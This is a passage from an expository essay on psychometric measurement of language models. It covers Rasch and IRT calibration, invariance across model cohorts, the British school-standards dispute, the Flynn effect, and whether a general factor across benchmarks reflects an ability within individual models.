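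Researchers often check invariance by correlating the difficulties estimated in two groups. *ROAR-CAT*, a study of an online reading test, found correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 between the original calibration sample and three school samples. It notes that sampling error would keep such correlations below 1 even if invariance were perfect. A correlation can also be misleadingly high. Suppose five items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in one group, and the middle item is a full unit harder in the other. The correlation is still 0.96, although a test-taker of ability 0 has a 27% chance of solving that item in the second group, compared with 50% in the first.

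Rupp, in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, shows that correlations can miss differences between groups, and calls the belief that these models guarantee invariance a myth. Invariance holds if the model is true for everyone it is applied to, and researchers need to test whether it is. Rupp also found that failures of invariance have only minor practical effects under many conditions, so a detectable failure may not matter in practice.

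### A zero and a unit

The zero and unit of Rasch's scale can be chosen freely, as in Birnbaum's model. Rasch proved that, for his kind of comparison, the scale is otherwise unique.

Wright suggested two ways to choose the zero. One is to pick a set of standard items and set the zero at the ability that gives even odds of solving them. The other is to pick standard persons and measure everyone else against them, much as Epoch AI assigns 150 to GPT-5. The first suits a population-free scale better because it does not depend on any test-taker. The unit can also be defined without a population, by setting discrimination to 1, so that a test-taker one unit more able than another has 2.72 times the odds of success on any item.

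The unit of a Rasch scale depends on the items in the test. Suppose all items in one test have a discrimination of 1 and all items in another have a discrimination of 2. Both tests fit Rasch's model. If researchers calibrate them separately, setting the discrimination to 1 each time, two language models that are one unit apart on the first test will be two units apart on the second, even though the difference in their ability is the same. Stenner, in *Objectivity*, contrasts this with temperature, which has the same Celsius value whatever thermometer one uses. He attributes this advantage to better theory about how the instruments work, and sees no fundamental reason why the social sciences should lack it.

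### The dispute over school standards

The most important test of these ideas came in Britain in the 1970s, when the government wanted to know whether school standards were rising or falling. Scores on reading tests that schools had used for decades had risen until the mid-1960s and then stopped rising. Goldstein (1979), in *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment*, pointed out that changes in language and teaching could have made the old tests harder, so the scores did not show that progress in reading had stopped.

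Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, making every item half a unit harder has the same effect on the results as making every pupil half a unit less able. The differences between items stay the same, so a check of invariance can't detect this drift. With language models, items probably drift towards being easier. If the answers to a whole benchmark leak into training data, all its items may become easier by a similar amount, which looks the same as a gain in ability.

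The government's Assessment of Performance Unit planned to use an item bank, a large stock of items calibrated on one Rasch scale. Covering the science curriculum alone would have taken 36 hours of testing, but with a bank each pupil could take a small selection of items. The unit could also keep the tests from becoming outdated by replacing old items with new ones on the same scale.

Goldstein thought that this last idea contradicted itself. If an item suits 1975 better than 1980, its difficulty relative to other items has changed, but on a Rasch scale relative difficulties are constant. The items that the bank was supposed to replace therefore could not belong to it. He also thought items were unlikely to have the same order of difficulty for all children, since schools taught different things in a different order, sometimes to produce different attainments.

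The charge of contradiction seems too strong. If most items keep their relative difficulties, developers can treat an outdated item as a new one and recalibrate it against the rest. But they can't tell from the answers whether the rest stayed the same or all drifted together. On that point, Goldstein was right that there is no absolute basis for comparison over time, at least if test results are the only evidence.

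Panayides and colleagues reply that measurement requires constant relative difficulty. In their view, if an item's relative difficulty differs between groups, the construct has changed and comparing the groups' scores makes little sense. They add that a test doesn't have to be perfectly one-dimensional as long as one dimension dominates. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, argue that anyone who speaks of "more" or "less" of something has already treated it as a single dimension. These arguments defend the requirement well, but they don't show that any particular test meets it. On monitoring standards, these writers even concede a good deal to Goldstein, because his complaint was that school tests would not meet the requirement.

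The two sides differed most over items that do not fit the model, which its defenders wanted to remove. *A Procedure for Sample-Free Item Analysis* includes a statistical test for finding "bad" items, and two British researchers whom Goldstein quotes wrote that items should fit the model, rather than the model fitting the items. Goldstein objected that the items that happen to fit would then define what the test measures. *The Rasch Model Still Does Not Fit* (Goldstein and Blinkhorn, 1982) gives the example of a mathematics test with far more algebra than geometry. The geometry items will not fit, but if the proportions were reversed, the algebra items would not fit. The analysis therefore reflects the mixture of items the developers chose and does not show which items are good.

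Removing misfitting items also makes invariance partly a result of selection. If 40 of 100 items change their relative difficulty between two groups and the developers drop them, the remaining 60 will look invariant in those two groups. The developers would have to test a third group to find out whether the 60 really are invariant. With language models, the developers would first drop the items whose relative difficulty had changed because of a new way of training, and these may be the most informative about what the new models can do.

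The result also depends on how sensitive the test of fit is. Wright recommended checking the fit by comparing an item's difficulty across groups with different scores. A British study of two physics examinations used a test of fit that Wright had helped to develop, and found that 38 of the 40 items fitted in one examination and 37 in the other. Goldstein and Blinkhorn cite an analysis of several other data sets in which a more sensitive test raised the average share of misfitting items from 16% to 69%.

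Goldstein won the argument in Britain, where, according to Panayides and colleagues, the Assessment of Performance Unit stopped using Rasch's model to track changes over time but kept using it to link results within a year. The large international school surveys, including PISA, still use Rasch's model or other forms of item response theory. Goldstein proposed instead giving each period its own suitable test and comparing groups within that period. Researchers could then tell whether the gap between two regions was wider in 1980 than in 1950, but not how much arithmetic had improved overall. They could compare open and commercial language models in the same way, but could not tell how much either had improved.

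Rasch claimed less than some of his followers did. In 1969 he told two British researchers that he did not expect his model to hold at all for items from different fields of mathematics. His 1977 article compares extending a frame of reference to discovering the gas law. An experimenter who has found how pressure depends on temperature at one volume has to repeat the work at other volumes, then with other amounts of gas and with other gases. Each time, the relationship could be completely different when a factor that had been held constant changes. Rasch planned to work on such extensions after he retired, but Kreiner (2010), in *Introduction to Georg Rasch's 1972 Retirement Lecture*, regards the lecture's remarks on them as mostly a statement of intent.

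Any calibration of item difficulty for language models covers only the training methods in use at the time. A new method may make all items easier to the same degree, or it may make long calculations easy while leaving questions about obscure facts as hard as before. Researchers can't use Rasch's derivation to predict which will happen, because it assumes that relative difficulties stay the same.

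## Do calibrations made on older models hold for newer ones?

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same items to an older cohort of language models and a later, stronger one, estimating item difficulties separately in each, and checking whether any items had become easier or harder relative to the rest. Most published checks make an easier comparison, between two parts of a single collection of models. This shows how precise the estimates are, but not whether they will hold for newer models.

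### Random halves and small additions

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. Rasch's model did not fit, because statistical tests on all eight benchmarks rejected its assumption that every question has the same discrimination. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations differed by a factor of about ten. The order of the questions by difficulty can therefore depend on which models are tested.

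The team used Birnbaum's model instead and checked how stable its estimates were. They split the models at random into two halves, calibrated the items on each half, and compared the discrimination of the top 25 items in one half with that of the same items in the other. These items kept an average of only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. Selection probably explains much of the drop. With fewer than 100 models in each half, some items separate strong models from weak ones almost perfectly by chance, and many of the top 25 will be items of this kind.

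Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then added priors, assumptions that make extreme parameter values less likely, and the share retained rose to 68% and 76%. Some of this improvement is automatic because the same priors pull the estimates from both halves towards the same typical values. Still, the priors left most of the other estimates unchanged, and they are probably worth using when calibrating a benchmark on a couple of hundred models.

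More complicated statistical models need even more test-takers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the misfit of two earlier calibrations using RMSEA, where by convention a value below 0.05 is good and one above 0.10 is poor. tinyBenchmarks, which had estimated up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models, had values from 364 to 647. Values that large are hard to interpret as a degree of misfit, and more likely mean that 395 models were too few to determine the parameters at all. The other calibration, metabench, ranged from 0.04 to 0.14. The paper's own system, ATLAS, estimates one ability per benchmark from more than 3,000 models and ranged from 0.04 to 0.07.

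A calibration can fit well and agree across random halves of the sample, yet still fail for the next cohort. Suppose a sample has 100 older models and 100 newer ones, and an item has a difficulty of 1 for the older models and −1 for newer models of the same ability. Each random half contains about 50 of each, so both halves produce an estimate close to 0. The item looks stable even though the estimate is wrong for every model. If a base model lands in one half and its further-trained versions in the other, the halves also agree partly because they contain near-copies.

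The same limitation applies to *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), which treats 17 language models as graders of students' answers and estimates how hard each answer is to grade. Difficulty estimates from separate halves of the graders agreed moderately to strongly, which is encouraging for such a small group, but every grader came from the same collection of models.

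Adding a few models to a calibration is an even weaker test. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Rasch's model to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 hard mathematics questions from the answers of 35 language models. When every language model answers every question, Rasch's model orders the questions by how many language models solved them. If 25 of the 35 solved one question and 15 solved another, adding five that solved only the second would change the counts to 25 and 20 and leave the order the same. Only questions whose counts differed by fewer than five could change places. So if the ranks barely move when five models join the 35, that is mostly because five models can add at most five to any count. A real test would calibrate the questions on the new models alone, and five models are far too few for that.

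### Items at the edge of the scale

A calibration provides the least information about the items that today's models fail, which are the ones that matter most for a stronger cohort. If no model in the sample solves an item, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note.

Priors keep the difficulty estimates of unsolved items finite, but they don't distinguish between those items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models with priors on all parameters. Any two items that all 102 models failed have identical data, so the method gives them the same difficulty, even though one might be slightly too hard for those models and the other unsolvable. If a later model solved half of these items, its results would show that they differ,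 but the old calibration would not show whether it had solved the easier or the harder half.

Fluid Benchmarking uses the calibration to choose the most informative items for each model, and it did very well in tests. On MMLU, it predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than random selection did, using a fiftieth as many items. But the tests used snapshots of six models at different stages of their initial training. The calibration excluded these six models and their relatives, which rules out the problem of near-copies. The snapshots were still not a stronger cohort than the calibration models, since many came from early in training, when a model can do very little.

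Many researchers remove uninformative items before they calibrate, which discards some of the hardest ones. ATLAS drops any item whose correlation with the models' total scores is below 0.1. If only the three best of 3,000 models solved an item, and each of the three had a total score three standard deviations above the average, the item's correlation would be about 0.095 and ATLAS would remove it. Removing it is sensible for the models in the sample, because the item doesn't distinguish among the other 2,997, but it could be one of the best items in the bank for measuring next year's models.

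Items with wrong answer keys cause a different kind of trouble. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 on seven benchmarks, leaving out models whose answers were too similar to another's. For each item they asked whether the answers fitted better if success rises with ability or if it falls. Success fell with ability on 874 of the 19,164 items they analysed, or about 5%, and 81% of these turned out to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. (An AI model combined the judgments of several strong models to decide this, so the check is not fully independent of the pattern it was checking.)

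In Rasch's model, a question with a wrong answer key seems to become harder with every generation of language models. Suppose the question has four options. Older models with an ability of −1 guess, and match the key 25% of the time, which implies a difficulty of 0.1. Newer models with an ability of 2 know the true answer and match the key only 5% of the time, which implies a difficulty of 4.9, although the question has not changed. The older calibration would have rated the question as ordinary, and the error might not have been detectable from the older models' answers.

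### Predicting strong models from weak ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on calibration and stronger models. It compares 11 methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 items and the full results of earlier models. The comparison covers 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each.

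In one setting, a random 75% of the models served as the earlier models, and the methods predicted results for the other 25%. In the other, the weakest half served as the earlier models, and the methods predicted results for the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Weak to strong, 50 items | Weak to strong, 200 items |
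|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample of items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory, combined version (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With a random split, regression using the earlier models cuts the error from 4.8 points to 2.9. When the new models are stronger than all the earlier ones, the same regression is off by 13.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the earlier models and taking a plain average of the 50 answers.

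The methods based on item response theory hold up much better than regression, probably because their curves give predictions for abilities that no earlier model had. But they too lose their advantage over the plain average, and using more items does not restore it. With 200 items, P-IRT's error is 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Adding items reduces the plain average's error, which comes only from sampling, but it does not remove errors in the calibration.

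This result could occur even if the items' true parameters are the same for every model, because weak models rarely solve hard items, so a calibration on them estimates those items poorly. The experiment can't separate poor estimates from real change, but both are equally bad for someone who has to evaluate a new model. However, Zhang and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from that of the earlier models, which suggests that a model's strength is not the only factor.

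The one method that reliably beat the plain average in both settings uses the earlier models more cautiously. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, first learns from the sampled items how the earlier models' answers predict the new model's answers, then predicts its success on all the other items. If the benchmark has N items and the sample has n, the estimate is

estimate = s + ((N − n)/N) × (p₂ − p₁)

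where s is the share of sampled items that the new model solved, p₁ is the predicted share for those same items and p₂ is the predicted share for the rest. Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 sampled items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the predictions are 55% for the sample and 52% for the rest. The sample was apparently a little easy, so the estimate comes down to 60 + 0.95 × (52 − 55), or about 57%. If the earlier models are a poor guide, the correction becomes useless but does not push the estimate systematically in one direction, because the items were chosen at random. The price of this safety is a small gain. When predicting strong models from weak ones, AIPW reduced the error of the plain average by 12.6% with 50 items and by only 2.3% with 200.

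*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern. When its earlier models come from the bottom half of the range and its test models from the top 30%, a plain random sample beats every method except AIPW on all four measures, two of which assess how well a method ranks the models. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) also reports that Yauney and colleagues found that ordering two similar models consistently takes so many items that random sampling does about as well as selecting items deliberately.

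### Splitting by release date

In these experiments the strong models were not necessarily newer than the weak ones. Li, Tang and colleagues split models by date, calibrating ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing the calibration on 322 released later. For each later model, they compared ability estimates from a short adaptive test and from the whole item bank. The average difference was 0.126 to 0.162 units, depending on the precision they required of the short test, compared with 0.084 to 0.120 with a random split. The error in predicting the percentage of correct answers rose from a little over 3 points with the random split to about 4.5 with the split by date.

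They also held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which have a different architecture from most of the others, and calibrated on the rest. The ability error was about the same as with a random split, and slightly smaller at two of the three precision settings. They conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well to new families and newer models.

For short tests of similar models, that conclusion seems fair. An additional error of about 0.04 units is small on a scale where the models range from about −3 to 3. But the comparison wouldn't reveal a drift that affects all items equally, because the short test and the whole bank use the same outdated difficulties and would be wrong by the same amount. The later models may also not have been very different from the earlier ones. Many models on this leaderboard derive from a few base models, so some of the 322 were probably closely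 related to models in the calibration sample.

Predictions of total scores also hold up fairly well over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. For 27 of the models, they predicted each model's scores using only five of its scores on other benchmarks and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, compared with 4.6 points when they hid scores at random regardless of date. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the number of known scores differed. Published scores are also noisy, and different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points.

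This is a much easier task than the one in which Zhang and colleagues saw most methods fail. Five benchmark scores can summarise thousands of answers, and the earlier data ran up to each model's release, so the newest of the earlier models were often nearly as good as the new one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list the recency of those models among the factors that affect a prediction's reliability. A total can also be predictable even when the difficulty of individual items changes. If a new training method makes ten items easier and ten others harder by the same amount, the total stays about the same, but the calibration of all twenty is wrong.

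### Finding the items that moved

Psychologists look for such items with tests of differential item functioning. Two calibrations usually have different zeros, so psychologists need anchors, which are items assumed to be stable, to align the scales.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method to compare languages. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered the same mathematics questions in 11 languages and the same general knowledge questions in seven. The researchers calibrated each language separately. To put each language on the same scale as English, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. After this alignment, they checked each non-anchor item for a shift in difficulty too large to be sampling error.

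On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items shifted. For these items, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage points. The true number of affected items may be lower, because the usual formula for sampling error treats the models as independent, and small open models are often related. Even a much lower number would be concerning, because the items were supposed to be identical. Discrimination was less stable than difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages on the mathematics items was 0.53 for the order of difficulty and 0.19 for the order of discrimination. Dhar and colleagues did not test individual items for shifts in discrimination, because they could not find anchors for it.

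The same procedure would work for two cohorts of models. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 among older models and −0.6 among newer ones. Adding 0.8 to all the newer difficulties lines up the scales. An item with a difficulty of 1.0 in the older cohort and −0.9 in the newer one then has an adjusted newer difficulty of −0.1, so it has become 1.1 units easier relative to the anchors. An older model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving it, while an equally able newer model has a 75% chance.

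The test uses the items with the most stable ranks as anchors. If those items are stable because all their answers leaked together, the test will treat them as unchanged and flag the items that did not leak as having become harder. The models' responses alone can't reveal this mistake, so researchers would need some other reason to trust the anchors, such as knowing that nobody outside the testing organisation has ever seen them.

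### The Flynn effect

Psychologists have faced the same question about people. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and researchers have long debated whether people became more intelligent or just better at the tests. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compares an earlier and a later cohort on each of five intelligence tests. One comparison used Dutch adults tested in 1967 and 1999.

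They fitted the factor model described earlier to both cohorts and tested whether the loadings and intercepts could be the same. If they are, a rise in the underlying trait should raise each subtest's average in proportion to its loading. Suppose the trait appears, based on all the subtests together, to have risen by half a standard deviation, and one subtest has a loading of 4 points per standard deviation. Its average should rise by 2 points. If it rises by 5, the trait does not account for the other 3, and two people with equal ability from different cohorts would get different scores on that subtest.

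Wicherts and colleagues found that measurement invariance between the cohorts was "untenable", though only some subtests were biased. Intelligence may still have risen, but the rise in scores doesn't show by how much. A rising benchmark score is ambiguous in the same way, and developers of language models are far more able to train for particular items than schools and parents ever were.

Drift can also make a population look worse than it is. After reports that intelligence scores in France were falling, Gonthier and Grégoire compared a recent sample with the sample used to calibrate an older version of the test. In the five subtests that showed a decline, about a quarter of the items were harder for the recent sample at equal ability. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores had fallen, with a correlation of 0.95. They concluded that there was no evidence of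 a real decline, because the items had become harder as French culture changed.

They could find this out because the original sample's answers to individual items still existed. For language models, whether such answers still exist depends on what evaluators keep. Many publish only total scores, and they often can't retest a retired model.

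## Does a general ability found across models exist in each model?

Researchers can study how scores on different benchmarks correlate across models even when evaluators have kept only total scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and many researchers take this as evidence of a general ability. If each model had such an ability, it would be a good candidate for the construct a lasting scale should measure. But the evidence comes from differences between models, so it may depend on which models researchers compared.

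### From correlations to a factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed that a single unobserved variable, general intelligence or g, accounted for the pattern. This idea led to factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that would explain the correlations among many observed ones.

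If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their standardised loadings. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a correlation of 0.72 with a coding benchmark and 0.63 with a law benchmark, and the coding and law benchmarks have a correlation of 0.56. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of coding and law, leaving the square of the mathematics loading:

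λ² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

The loading is therefore 0.9 for mathematics, and the same method gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three benchmarks, or 65% on average. Testing the theory requires a fourth benchmark, because one factor can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations exactly. If the fourth benchmark's correlation with mathematics is 0.45, its loading must be 0.5, so its correlations with coding and law should be 0.40 and 0.35.

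Many studies of language models use a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Unlike factor analysis, it makes no allowance for error in individual benchmarks. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component captures this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.5 would give 60%. Both techniques start from a table of correlations, which contains no information about how any one test-taker produces its answers.

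### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with usually 40 to 50% in people.

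They had expected to find four narrower abilities, taken from research on human intelligence, beneath the general factor. That statistical model produced impossible results (negative variances), and they arrived at their final one by exploring the data. Correlations this high still clearly show a general factor, but the rest of the structure needs confirmation on other language models.

Newer samples give similar figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a 2026 analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding,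 and 0.68 across categories. Epoch combines benchmarks into a single index because of this agreement.

The number of factors also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. In September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *BenchMIRT*, which analyzes 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six about reasoning and ten from a safety suite. It uses a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. Without information about what each benchmark was for, the analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. Ai2 would have been very unlikely to find a safety dimension if it had used only the six reasoning benchmarks.

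The two dimensions did not always match the benchmarks' labels. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, aligned much more closely with reasoning. So did WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, but in the opposite direction: better reasoners got lower scores, because a model scores higher when it refuses or fails to provide the knowledge. Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis from scratch. That is evidence that the calculation is stable, but it doesn't show that a different set of models would give the same dimensions.

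### How turnover creates a factor

A general factor can appear even when models have no ability in common. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills, but developers improve both skills every year. A model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a trend T, which depends only on its release date, and a separate part that is independent of everything else:

X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂

Suppose T has a variance of 4 across all the models tested, and E₁ and E₂ each have a variance of 1. The scores on each benchmark then have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so the correlation between the two benchmarks is 4/5, or 0.80. Among models released on the same date, T is constant and the correlation is zero, so a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other once the release date is known.

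With five such benchmarks, the first principal component would capture 84% of the variance in the pooled data, more than most of the studies above report, even though each component would capture only 20% among models released on the same date. The correlation depends heavily on the length of the period. If releases are evenly spread, models from a period a quarter as long have a sixteenth of the trend variance, or 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

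Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which different tests could more easily rank in different orders.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how much of the factor comes from such a trend. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance.

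A shared linear trend therefore does not explain the whole factor, at least in this small sample. The correction could be too weak, because models released on the same day can differ greatly in size. It could also be too strong, because subtracting the trend removes part of any real general ability that has risen over time.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He considers the drop real because the models in each period were released so close together that there is almost no trend. But the first period lasted 13 months, and by his own estimate scores on the MATH benchmark were rising by 34 points a year. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. If the later models were closer together in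 ability, correlations would have fallen without any specialisation.

His evidence for hidden trade-offs has a similar problem. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But all five benchmarks had almost the same weight in that component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. Some pairs, such as competition mathematics and advanced science questions, were still positively correlated, which may be a real sign of a narrower ability.

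### Is the factor just size?

Differences in size seem more important than turnover in explaining Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Their models ranged from about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to more than 80 billion. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the factor, and so accounted for about 29% of its variance. Turnover is probably not the main explanation, because the middle half of the models were submitted to Hugging Face within about 100 days of one another, though submission dates are only a rough guide to release dates.

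Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, separated a general factor from factors specific to six benchmarks, using more than 4,000 entries from a later Hugging Face leaderboard and accounting for the close relationships among many of the entries. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed. Ranking models by the general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's (correlation 0.86), but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by this factor. A factor that is real in this statistical sense can therefore be a poor basis for choosing the best model.

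Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for size. The data were scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then made two changes. The "structured capabilities model" lets size influence the factors directly, and it replaces each score p with

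log((p − c) / (1 − p))

where c is the score expected from guessing. This stretches the scale near the top. On a task with four options, a rise from 85% to 95% counts for almost twice as much as one from 40% to 50%. With both changes, the dominant factor gave way to three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

The comparison in Kearns's thesis does not support its conclusion that including size reveals the general factor to be an illusion. A version that transformed the scores but left out size also had three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation alone was enough to split the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Splitting a factor also does not prove that its parts have nothing in common. Kearns's model allows factors to correlate, and all three large factors rise with size.

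A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. Size clearly matters, but most of the correlation remains after this adjustment. Some of the remainder could come from the amount and quality of training data, which vary widely among models of the same size.

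### Between models and within one model

None of this shows that a general ability exists inside a particular model. Suppose an analysis gives models of a certain ability a 70% chance of solving an item. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish two things this could mean. Each of these models might solve the item in 70% of repeated attempts, or 70% of them might always solve it and the rest might never solve it. In the second case, the figure describes the group but none of its members. A single round of testing cannot show which is true.

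To apply the figure to individuals, researchers have to assume that the same statistical model holds within each test-taker as between test-takers. This assumption, called local homogeneity, doesn't follow from the statistical model's other assumptions. Researchers can't test it on people, who would remember their earlier attempts, but testing it on language models is much easier.

Even if every model had the same 70% chance, a model's abilities might not rise and fall together. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on both a coding benchmark and a law benchmark. Their developers then train each model further on code, which raises its coding score by 5 points and lowers its law score by 5. Across all six versions, the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95, so a factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though the two scores moved in opposite directions within each model.

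Hardy and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were much better on the part of an instruction-following benchmark that the general factor did not explain, but tended to be worse on the corresponding part of a benchmark of reasoning about stories. This could reflect a real trade-off, but the study compared different models, so it does not show what the training did to any one of them.

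In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar described the conditions under which differences between people have the same structure as one person's variation over time. Everyone must follow the same statistical process, and its averages and correlations must stay constant over time. He argued that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions, because people differ from one another, develop and learn.

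Language models don't meet these conditions either. A model's ability doesn't vary over time while its parameters are fixed, although its answers may. If its developer keeps training it, its ability does vary, but the average is supposed to rise. A developer therefore can't infer from a correlation across hundreds of models whether improving one model's mathematics will also improve its coding.

A factor score, like any score on a scale that takes its zero and unit from a group, can change while the test-taker stays the same. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) gives the example of John, whose general intelligence score would fall if the population's average rose, and would no longer refer to anything if everyone else died.

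Krakauer's scores for language models work the same way. He set the weakest of his 19 models to 0 and the strongest to 100, which put GPT-4 at 58. If he added a model twice as far from the weakest as the current strongest, GPT-4's score would fall to about 29, although GPT-4 had not changed. Fixed reference points would prevent this, but they would not show that the score corresponds to anything within GPT-4.

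Borsboom was replying to the argument that a cause of differences between people must also act within at least one of them. He showed that a purely between-person reading is logically consistent, but did not find it plausible or adequate for the ways psychologists use such factors. For example, someone who looks for the neural basis of intelligence assumes there is something to find in an individual brain. Likewise, anyone who says a model solved a problem because of its general reasoning ability is making a claim about that model.

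Researchers can test whether a change raised a model's general ability the same way they study the Flynn effect, by checking whether scores on different tests rise in proportion to the tests' loadings on the general factor. If more training adds 9 points to a model's mathematics score and none to its coding or law scores, the training has improved something narrower than general ability. Finding the predicted proportions in several models, after several kinds of change, would be much better evidence for a general ability within individual models than another large correlation table, and it would require experiments on each model.

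### A cause or an ability?

Even if the factor reflects a real shared cause, that cause need not be an ability. It could be training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, since more compute tends to improve performance on many tasks at once. Similarly, among children aged 6 to 16, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all correlate because of age, which is not an ability.

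Under the causal definition of validity, a benchmark could be a valid test of training compute, because training compute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Such a test would be of little use, since developers already know how much compute they used.

Comparing models with equal compute would help but not settle the question. If scores still correlated, they would need another common cause, which could be a general ability or a developer with better data. If the correlations disappeared, compute might have improved many unrelated skills separately or determined a single ability that affected every score. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to improve performance in other ways, such as with better data or more time to reason, and check whether the scores always rose in the same proportions.

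Psychologists have long known that a general factor does not require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Suppose models have 100 independent skills and each benchmark depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks then share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.60. All the benchmarks would correlate positively, and the general factor would be roughly the number of skills a model had. That number would be a true description of each model, but it would summarise the skills rather than cause them.

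Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two such explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

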